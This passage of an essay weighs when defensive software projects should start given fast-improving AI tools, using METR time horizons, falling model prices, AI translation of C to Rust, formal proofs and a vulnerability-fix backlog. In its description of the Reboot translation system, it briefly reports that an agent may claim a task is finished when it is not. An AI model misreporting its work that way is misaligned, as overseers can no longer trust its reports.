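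The wait calculation uses the growth rate of speed. Price can replace speed in some projects, but reach can't, even though the most commonly quoted figures measure reach.

### Measuring reach

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and compares their success with the time human experts need for the same work. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it will probably complete half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

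According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster recent doubling time of four months. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve.

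The twelve-hour estimate is rough. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model and often had to guess how long a human would take. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the same tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

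The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the trend describes ordinary work. He compared projections of METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's performance inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the doubling time for real work may be longer too.

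The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index was released in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why reach does not belong in the formula

If a tool's speed doubles every four months, the critical duration is 5.8 months. A doubling every seven months gives 10.1 months, and a doubling every twelve gives 17.3. But METR's four and seven months are doubling times for the difficulty of tasks AI can complete, and METR says that a horizon does not measure how long the AI works. An AI that becomes able to do tasks twice as difficult does not necessarily do the same task in half the time.

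Most large defensive projects consist of many smaller pieces, and the tool's time horizon only has to be long enough for one piece at a time. METR likewise counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or AI systems could share them. A team that wants to rewrite a thousand small libraries (collections of code that other programs use) needs a tool that can handle the hardest one. Beyond that, a longer horizon doesn't help, and the finish date depends on how fast the tool works and how many copies the team can run.

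The formula also assumes that every doubling is worth the same, which is not true of reach. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily with length. A move from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* extends this point to all measures of AI capability, none of which has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. On the Remote Labor Index, the score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months, which is about four doublings, and it can double only once more before it would pass 100 percent.

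The formula still works only if the job is within reach of today's tool. If it isn't, the job would never end at today's speed, so the job length N has no value and the formula gives no answer. In that case, the planner first has to estimate when a tool will be good enough to do the work.

Suppose the hardest pieces of a project would each take a human expert 64 hours, and the best tool has a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon would reach 64 hours after two doublings, which would take 8 months at METR's faster rate and 14 months at the slower one. The tool would still fail at about half of those pieces. Once a good enough tool exists, the team can estimate how long the whole project would take with it, and should start immediately if that is less than the critical duration.

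### Speed and price

METR says that AI agents are typically several times as fast as people on tasks the agents complete, partly because agents need to look up less and often write working code in one attempt. METR does not publish exact times because they vary greatly depending on which company runs the model, so its data don't show how long agents take to double in speed.

Prices are better documented, and a falling price has the same effect as rising speed if a team has a fixed monthly budget and can divide the job among many AI agents. When the price halves, the team can run twice as many agents and finish the work twice as fast. Gottbrath and colleagues reasoned the same way, since their version of Moore's law was about how much computing power a given sum buys. A falling price doesn't speed up a job that a single agent must do from beginning to end, or the work of a team that can already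 afford all the agents it can use.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price at which any AI model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). The price of a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first achieved it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), found declines of 5- to 10-fold a year on tests that included software engineering.

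Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a much lower figure from 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, so g is 0.73 per year. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and the number of tokens they use (the fragments of text that AI companies bill for) rose faster than the price per token fell.

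| Measurement | Fall in price over a year | Time to halve (months) | Critical duration (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, newly achieved score | 75-fold | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 | 5.2 to 7.5 |
| Roodman and Bye, two years later | 4.7-fold | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 11.4 | 16.4 |
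| Zhu, per completed task | none | never | no limit |

If Roodman and Bye's average is right, a team should delay any job longer than about five months, but if Zhu's figure for completed tasks is right, no job is long enough to justify waiting for lower prices.

Zhu's last figure is the closest to what a defensive team would spend, because the team pays for completed work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly argued that the cost of finished work includes retries and the person who approves the result, so it probably falls much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score. Another reader suspected that part of the price decline was subsidized by investors, because AI companies sell at a loss. But the price of a completed task doesn't measure how long the task takes, so a team with plenty of money could still work faster if it waited.

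### Rewriting and proving software

Two kinds of defensive project show more directly what AI can do. The first is rewriting old C code in a memory-safe language such as Rust. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the think tank IFP, called for a new nonprofit that would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used code into Rust before 2030, at a cost of $100 million, or a dollar a line. IFP estimates that memory errors cause about 70 percent of the security flaws in C and its relative C++, and that the project would save about $2 billion.

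IFP treats rapid progress in AI as a reason to start the rewrite now, because the tools have become good enough that human review takes more time than translation. But in a footnote, it recommends waiting rather than spending heavily on special software to help current models with difficult translations, because it expects better general models to solve some of these problems anyway. It would leave much of the tool-building to the AI companies.

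In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) describe Reboot, a system that translated six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. The interpreters ranged from 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Earlier AI agents had translated standalone programs of hundreds to thousands of lines.

Reboot first removes features from the C program, one or a few at a time, until only a very simple version remains. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, that version could do little more than print fixed text. AI agents translate the simple version into Rust, then restore the features step by step, testing the whole program each time. Other agents check the results, because an agent may report that it has finished when it has not.

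Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. A person had to step in 1 to 11 times per translation, for about five minutes each time. The six programs total about 70,000 lines, so the cost was somewhere between 6 and 13 cents a line. At that rate, the AI work for all of IFP's 100 million lines would cost $6 million to $13 million, a small part of the budget.

The translations still need work before they can replace the originals. They passed all the tests available to the system, but only 62 to 92 percent of a separate set that Wang and colleagues withheld from it. Most were also slower than the C versions, typically taking 1.3 to 1.5 times as long to run. But translation did improve security. When the team put 20 old flaws back into mujs and translated it, the memory errors among them disappeared.

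IFP acknowledges that when old code is translated wholesale, a project's own tests may be too weak to show that the translation behaves like the original. The hidden tests support that concern. IFP also expects attackers to turn to flaws that a new language does not remove, and warns that volunteers who maintain a C library may not know enough Rust to maintain the translation.

The second kind of project is proving that software is correct. The best-known example is seL4, the kernel (central part) of an operating system, whose proof took 20 person-years. Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

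Claude proved much less about each library than the seL4 team proved about its kernel. The seL4 proof shows that the code follows a detailed specification. Claude's proofs, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries. They show that these programs will finish without a crash or a memory error for any input under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of one type of processor and of Linux. A library that gave the wrong answer every time could still pass, and the proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use.

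We can't calculate a doubling time by comparing the 20 person-years with Claude's work, because the properties are so different. The change looks more like an increase in what projects can prove than an increase in speed. A few years ago, a project that owned one of these libraries and wanted such a proof had no practical way to get one.

### The example project

Suppose a defensive project would take a team 36 months with today's AI tools, and the tools double in speed every 6 months. This matches a fourfold fall in price each year, a little slower than Roodman and Bye's rate for scores that are two years old. Today's tools can already do all the work, and the team must keep the tools it starts with. All the figures are invented to show how changing each assumption affects the answer.

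The project would take 36 months if the team started now, which is 4.16 times the critical duration of 8.7 months. The team should wait 12.3 months, according to the formula that gave the best launch date for a starship. Its tools will then be 4.16 times as fast, so it can do the work in 8.7 months and finish in month 21.0 instead of month 36.

The team might be wrong about the doubling time. The last column of this table shows what happens if it waits 12.3 months anyway:

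| Actual doubling time (months) | Best wait (months) | Finish after the best wait | Finish after a 12.3-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| 6 | 12.3 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| 12 | 12.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 36.0 | 37.5 |
| No progress | 0 | 36.0 | 48.3 |

Varying the doubling time between 4 and 12 months changes the finish date a great deal but hardly moves the best start date. Faster growth makes waiting more valuable, but it also means the team can stop waiting sooner. No steady growth rate could justify a wait of more than 13.2 months for this project. The best wait is c·ln(N/c), where c is the critical duration and N is the job length. This is largest when c equals N/e, and the wait is then also N/e, or about 37 percent of the job length.

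The team doesn't need to know the growth rate precisely, though the rate matters more for shorter projects. For a 12-month job, a team that expects speed to double every 4 months should wait about 4 months, while one that expects it to double every 12 months should start now.

The assumption that progress will continue matters more. Suppose the team waits until month 12.3 to start, as planned. If tools stop improving today, it finishes in month 48.3, more than a year later than if it had started immediately. If tools improve on schedule for 3.6 months and then stop, it finishes in month 36, the same as if it had started immediately. If they stop improving any later than that, the team finishes sooner by waiting.

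The team can also change its plan. If it sees no progress for three months and starts then, it finishes in month 39. But new models arrive at irregular intervals, so a few months without one are weak evidence that progress has ended.

### Which way forecasters have erred

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and Todd suggests that someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

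Todd lists forecasts, including his own, that underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's horizon at an 80 percent success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

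The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by two of the scenario's writers (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. An error of that size would barely change the best start date for the example project. If the team expected a doubling every 6 months and got one every 8, it would finish in month 24.7 instead of 21.0, but no other start date would have brought the finish forward by more than a day or two.

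Underestimating the rate of improvement can cause a longer delay. If the team had expected speed to double every 24 months when it actually doubled every 6, it would have started after about six weeks and finished in month 32.2, eleven months later than necessary. That is almost as long as the 12.3 months it would lose by waiting for progress that never came.

If both mistakes lose about a year, the more common one deserves more weight, and Todd's evidence suggests that the more common one is expecting too little progress. But his examples are mainly test scores, time horizons and company revenue, and none measures speed on work that AI could already do. Progress could also halt in the next twelve months, even after eighteen months of surprisingly fast gains.

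### If growth accelerates

The formula assumes a constant growth rate, but AI might improve faster and faster if AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. A simple way to model this is to let speed grow in proportion to 1/(T − t), where t is the time from today and T is a date at which speed would become infinite. With today's speed set to 1,

speed = T ÷ (T − t)

A team that starts after s months needs N·(T − s) ÷ T months for the work, so

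finish = s + N·(T − s) ÷ T = N + s·(1 − N/T)

This is a straight line, so there is no best start date in the middle. If the job is shorter than T, each month of waiting delays the finish, so the team should start now. If the job is longer than T, each month of waiting moves the finish earlier, so the team should wait until the end. A job exactly as long as T finishes on the same date whenever the team starts.

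If T is 48 months, the 36-month project should start today, because waiting 12 months would move the finish to month 39. If T is 24 months, a team finishes in month 36 if it starts today, month 30 if it starts in month 12, and month 26 if it starts in month 20.

With steady growth, the critical duration stays fixed, and the team waits until the job has shrunk to that length. Here the critical duration is the time left until T, so it shrinks too, and the time needed for the job falls in exact proportion to it. A job that takes twice the critical duration today will still take twice the critical duration next year, so the team always has a reason to keep waiting. Kennedy feared this situation when he suggested that accelerating growth could strengthen the incentive trap.

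No real tool can become infinitely fast, so the acceleration would have to end before T. The team would have to guess when, and if it guessed too late, it would lose time waiting for gains that had already slowed.

METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than this kind of accelerating curve did. Newer evidence suggests that progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders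 can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A single doubling of the growth rate is much milder than the curve above. If it came in month 6 of the example, so that speed doubled every 3 months from then on, the best start would move only from month 12.3 to month 12.2, and the team would finish in month 16.5.

The all-or-nothing answer applies only if each improvement keeps making the next one come sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this is more likely than it used to be, but far from certain. AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without a shortage of computing power holding it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about how much such a shortage limits research. A shortage could still slow research later, since researchers need chips to test their ideas however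 many AI assistants they have.

The acceleration may also be uneven. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Writing proofs fits that description. But before anyone can prove a program correct, someone must decide what it should do. That depends more on judgement, where the evidence of acceleration is weaker. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America.

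## Changing to a better tool after the start

The example project takes 36 months from today only because its team keeps the same AI tools to the end. Few software teams have to do that. When a company releases a better model, a team can often use it the same day for the rest of the job. A reader of One Useful Thing, a newsletter about using AI, made this objection to the wait calculation and added that a team that changes models keeps its knowledge of the problem, its data and its tests. The reader suggested that the lesson might be to prepare for progress rather than wait for it.

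### The finish date when the tool is always current

Suppose the team always uses the best tool available and changing tools costs nothing. With today's speed set to 1, the team's speed after t months is e^(gt). The work it does between the start, s, and the finish, F, is the area under that curve, and it has to add up to the job length:

(e^(gF) − e^(gs)) ÷ g = N

This rearranges to e^(gF) = gN + e^(gs). Taking logarithms and writing the result in doubling times gives

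finish = h·log₂(gN + 2^(s/h))

The start date, s, appears only in the term 2^(s/h), which grows with s. A later start therefore always means a later finish.

In the example project, gN is 4.16 and h is 6 months. If the team starts today, it finishes after 6·log₂(5.16), or 14.2 months. The last two columns of this table assume that it spends the same amount every month it works and always has current tools:

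| Start (months from now) | Finish with locked-in tools | Finish with current tools | Months of spending | Spending saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 14.2 | 14.2 | none |
| 3 | 28.5 | 14.9 | 11.9 | 16% |
| 6 | 24.0 | 15.7 | 9.7 | 31% |
| 12 | 21.0 | 18.2 | 6.2 | 57% |
| 18 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 74% |
| 24 | 26.3 | 26.0 | 2.0 | 86% |

A short wait delays the finish very little. If the team takes the first month off, it misses a month of work at today's speed, but it can make that up in about six days at the end, when its tools are more than five times as fast. Each additional month of waiting adds a longer delay, and after a year, each further month delays the finish by about half a month.

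The team that starts today does only 24 percent of the job in its first six months, 48 percent in the next six, and the remaining 28 percent in a little over two months. So it can begin with the tasks that better tools will help with least. Another reader of One Useful Thing was already writing a novel this way. He worked on the plot, themes and characters himself and left drafting the scenes until later, when he expected to have a better model.

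Being able to change tools during the project also changes the advice for the company with ten years of C code to rewrite, whose tools double in speed every two years. If it had to keep the tools it started with, it should wait 3.6 years before starting. If it can change tools, it should start now, because by the same formula it would finish in 4.3 years, compared with 5.6 years if it waited 3.6 years first.

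Starting now is also fastest at any other growth rate, because a team that started earlier has done more of the job by any given date. This holds even if growth accelerates. If the tools' speed would become infinite in month 24, a team that must keep the tools it starts with should keep waiting, but a team that always uses the latest tools should start now and would finish in month 18.6.

The team also does not need every new release. If it upgrades only every six months, it finishes in month 16.5. If it upgrades only once, after a year, it finishes in month 18, three months before a team that waits for the best start date and then keeps its tools. A team allowed only one upgrade would finish less than a week sooner by waiting three or four months before starting.

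### Saving money instead of time

Waiting still saves money. A six-month wait cuts the team's spending by 31 percent and delays the finish by a month and a half. A twelve-month wait cuts spending by 57 percent and delays the finish by four months. A manager could reasonably choose either wait, but would have to justify it by the savings.

How long to wait depends on what a late finish costs. At any start date s, waiting slightly longer saves gN ÷ 2^(s/h) months of the team's budget for each month it delays the finish. Today that ratio is 4.16. If each month of delay costs more than 4.16 times the monthly budget, the team should start immediately. Otherwise it should wait until the ratio has fallen to the cost of a month's delay divided by the monthly budget.

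For a team that spends $100,000 a month, the results are:

- if a month's delay costs $416,000 or more, start now;
- if it costs $200,000, wait 6.3 months;
- if it costs $100,000, wait 12.3 months.

The last answer equals the best wait when the tools are locked in. A manager who applies the starship formula to a software project will get the right start date if a month's delay happens to cost the same as a month's work. For a defensive project, the cost of delay includes the harm the defense would have prevented, which may be many times the team's budget.

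These savings depend on tools improving, but starting now gives the earliest finish whether or not they do. If tools stop improving, a team that waits a year pays the same and finishes a year later. The savings also depend on the team costing nothing while it waits. A company that keeps paying engineers with nothing else to do saves only the cost of the AI.

### Buying, swapping and renting chips

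Developers who train AI models can also replace their chips during a run, but this doesn't always help. Sevilla and colleagues found that a developer with a fixed budget gains nothing by swapping hardware. Each dollar buys the most computation by the deadline if the developer spends it on chips about 3.6 years earlier. This is true of every dollar, so the developer has no reason to hold some back for an upgrade.

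The example team benefits from new tools because it pays for them by the month. The developer buys chips outright, so to afford new ones later, it has to buy fewer at the start.

Growing budgets make swapping more useful. If a developer can't add chips during the run, it should wait until it has more money, and the best run lasts only 9.1 months when better chips and growing budgets are the only improvements. If it can spend new money on new chips as the money arrives, it has no such reason to wait, so the best length goes back to 3.6 years and depends only on how fast chips improve.

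In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added another case that Sebastian DeLorenzo had worked out. The developer can add new chips during the run but has to keep the training method it chose at the start. The best run then lasts 10.2 months, compared with 6.5 months if the chips are fixed too. A developer that chooses its method early misses later improvements to it, and this alone is enough to shorten the best run from 3.6 years to less than one.

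Sevilla and colleagues expect their model not to apply to a developer that rents its chips, at least when the run needs only a small share of the chips on the market. Rental prices fall over time, and many chips can share the work of training. The developer therefore has an incentive to wait, then rent a very large number of chips for a short run just before the deadline.

The example team could try the same thing with AI agents. Suppose it still finishes in month 14.2 but does the entire job in the last month, with as many agents as it needs. It would spend 7.4 times its usual monthly budget instead of 14.2 times, a saving of 48 percent.

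### Running many copies at the end

This plan works only if many agents can share the job. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes an easy case and a hard one. Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. They wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

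At first, the compiler failed many separate tests, so each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single enormous task. The agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, which made sixteen agents no more useful than one. Carlini got them working in parallel again by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. Each agent could then look for bugs in a different set of files.

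Anthropic had a similar problem when it set dozens of Claude agents to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents had to *formalize* the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995, that is, to write it out in enough detail for a computer to check every step. In the first attempts, they lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which maps the statements still to prove and shows which ones depend on which.

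A team that has left everything to the last month doesn't have time for failed attempts like these. Carlini needed to see the agents get stuck before he could divide the work differently.

Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of the example project consists of steps that one agent must do in sequence, those steps take 3.6 months with today's tools. Falling prices don't shorten them, so if only prices improve, the team has to begin them by month 10.6 to finish in month 14.2.

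The chips may also be unavailable when the team wants them. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A team that waited those five months would have got about 28 percent fewer chip-hours for its money. In early 2026, every type of GPU was sold out for customers who wanted chips without a long contract.

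The market has since turned to a sudden surplus, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A team that planned its big month for early 2026 would have faced high rental prices, while one that planned it for later in the year might have found a bargain. Better software could still have made up for the higher prices, because the cost of a finished task depends on the model as well as the chips. But a team that needs seven times its usual capacity in one particular month has much more to lose from a shortage than one that rents a steady amount.

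### What stays locked in

A software team can change its AI model more easily than anything else in the project. If the team bought its own chips, it has already spent the money that could have paid for better ones. A long rental contract has a similar effect until it ends. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups had been quietly trying to pass on capacity they had committed to (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). If prices are falling, a startup that finds another customer will probably recover only part of what it is paying.

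Early design decisions are also hard to change. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has led a project since 2024 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for proofs. In his talk *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (Buzzard, 2026), he pointed out that a project has to maintain its earliest code until the end. Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, keep changing, and their developers don't promise that old code will work with new versions, so the team that starts first has the most old code to maintain.

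A new tool may also have to redo earlier work. Suppose the example team starts now, changes tools once, after a year, and then keeps the new ones. How much of the first year's work it can keep determines the finish date:

| First year's work the team can keep | Finish (months from now) |
|---|---|
| All | 18.0 |
| Half | 19.5 |
| None | 21.0 |

Even if the team throws everything away and wastes a year's spending, it finishes at the same time as a team that spent the year waiting. It would finish later only if the old work slowed it down, for example if users already depended on a bad design or the engineers spent months trying to save code they should have deleted.

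### Early starters and late starters

The Human Genome Project started early and later changed its machines. The publicly funded project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. By 1998, it had used about half of that time and finished only a few percent of the sequence. That May, the biologist Craig Venter and an instrument maker announced a new company, later named Celera, to sequence the genome in three years using a new machine that automated much more of the work.

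The manufacturer also sold the new machines to the public project, which bought large numbers of them and changed its schedule to produce a rough draft first. If the public laboratories had been unable to replace their machines, Celera would probably have been far ahead of them. The two groups announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000, and the public project declared its finished sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan.

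The public project kept its own method, though some retellings say it switched to Celera's. Celera broke up the entire genome at random and used computers to put the pieces back in order. The public laboratories first divided the genome into large pieces whose positions they had mapped, then broke up each piece separately. They changed machines but kept using the maps they had spent years making. Celera also used the public project's data, which was freely available online, and scientists on the two sides later disagreed about how much Celera's result depended on it. Part of Celera's speed came from work the public project had already done, so that speed is weak evidence that the public project should have waited.

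A project to formalize a mathematical proof changed tools more abruptly. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved which arrangement of equal spheres fills eight-dimensional space most densely. She and Sidharth Hariharan started a project in March 2024 to formalize the proof in Lean. Volunteers wrote definitions, a detailed plan and about 20,000 lines of code. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI model called Gauss completed the formal proof in five days in February 2026, working directly from the volunteers' plan and code. The code grew to about 80,000 lines.

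This matches the pattern in the example project, where most of the work happens near the end. But Gauss did less than the number of lines suggests, because it repeated itself and proved facts that were already in Mathlib. A later pass cut the code to 60,000 lines, which Hariharan and colleagues found harder than generating the proof. They are still working out how closely Gauss followed the intended argument, and may replace parts of its proof. The volunteers wanted readable code that other mathematicians could reuse, so their project was still unfinished after the five days.

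A project that started later than Buzzard's was the first to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. In an April 2026 talk, Buzzard joked that he could spend his grant on a cruise around the world, come back in 2028 and formalize the whole theorem in a week with whatever tools were available. He expected that by 2029 his project would have reduced the theorem to results known in the 1980s, and he couldn't see a way to formalize all of it by then. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the start of the successful run to 7 August 2026, four months after the talk, and the run took eleven days.

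Buzzard was free to change tools, and he asked an AI to write one of the definitions he needed. The first version was wrong, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought it would be easier to write the definition himself. That was a sensible conclusion in April. The formula for a tool that is always current assumes that a team changes tools as soon as a better one exists. In practice, a team first has to find out that the new tool is better for its particular job, and a test result can be out of date within months.

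The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* compares the costs. Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million. At the list price of a similar model, the text Claude generated in the successful run would have cost about $300,000, though Anthropic used an internal model and has not published its actual costs. The $300,000 estimate leaves out the failed attempts and the earlier work Claude built on. Claude's proof begins with a step from the Buzzard project's plan and adapts 106 files from that project and one other.

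## Checking and rollout, which faster AI does not shorten

A better AI model speeds up only the work that AI does. The example project has so far consisted entirely of that work, but most real projects also need people to read the new code, test it and persuade the owners of other systems to install it.

Suppose that 24 of the 36 months are AI work, and the other 12 are human checking and installation that come afterwards. With locked-in tools,

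finish = s + 24 ÷ 2^(s/6) + 12

The last 12 months take the same time whenever the team starts, so they don't affect the best start date. The team should plan as if the job took 24 months, and wait until the AI work has shrunk to the critical duration of 8.7 months. That happens after 8.8 months, instead of the 12.3 months it would take if AI could speed up everything. The team then finishes in month 29.5, so waiting saves 6.5 months instead of 15.

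| Human steps (months out of 36) | Best wait | Finish after the best wait | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
| 12 | 8.8 | 29.5 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 6.3 | 33.0 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 35.5 | 0.5 |
| 28 | 0 | 36.0 | 0 |

Human steps reduce the possible saving more than they shorten the wait, which makes waiting a worse bet. With no human steps, the team gains 15 months if the tools improve on schedule and loses 12.3 if they don't improve at all. With 12 months of human steps, it gains 6.5 or loses 8.8. If those are the only two possibilities and the team can't change its plan, the chance that the tools improve on schedule has to be at least 58 percent to justify the wait, up from 45 percent with no human steps.

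### Starting the slow steps first

Some of the human work doesn't depend on what the AI produces, such as agreeing on what the new software must do, building a test laboratory, and finding out who still runs the old version. This work will take as long next year as it does now, so each month's delay in starting it pushes the finish back by a month. The team should start it now, even if the AI work should wait.

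The order of the steps can matter more than the start date. If the team can do all 12 months of human work first, it starts the AI work in month 12 with tools four times as fast as today's and finishes in month 18. That is almost a year earlier than if the human work comes last, because the tools improve while the team does work it has to do anyway.

People can start checking code as soon as the first piece is finished. Suppose the team always uses current tools, and its reviewers could check and install the whole project in 12 months if they never had to wait for work. At first, the AI produces work half as fast as the reviewers can handle it. It matches their speed by month 6, and unchecked work then piles up until the AI finishes in month 11.5. The reviewers finish in month 13.7.

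| Start (months from now) | Finish if AI speeds up the whole job | Finish with people checking alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 15.7 | 18.0 |
| 12 | 18.2 | 24.0 |

When AI could speed up the whole job, a six-month wait delayed the finish by only a month and a half. Here it delays the finish by more than four months, and each further month of waiting delays it by another full month. This is because the reviewers have nothing to review during the wait, and better tools can make up only for the lost AI work.

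### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Anthropic's search for security flaws has produced an unchecked pile of this kind. Its Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gives outside organisations access to a powerful model called Mythos so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the code. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

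| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 37,966 |
| Those that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those that Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Those that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Those for which maintainers released a fix | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some of them will turn out to be mistaken.

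By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next five and a half months, it sent about 3,500 more reports, and maintainers released 532 more fixes. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the reports they already have, assuming that all of them need a fix.

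Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted fewer fixes in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained 4,613 entries but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

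KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German website about AI, explains most of the gap between 217 and 629. The larger figure includes every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report, while the smaller one includes only findings marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft fix in their own products. 629 is probably the better estimate, though it still means only about one fix for every eight reports.

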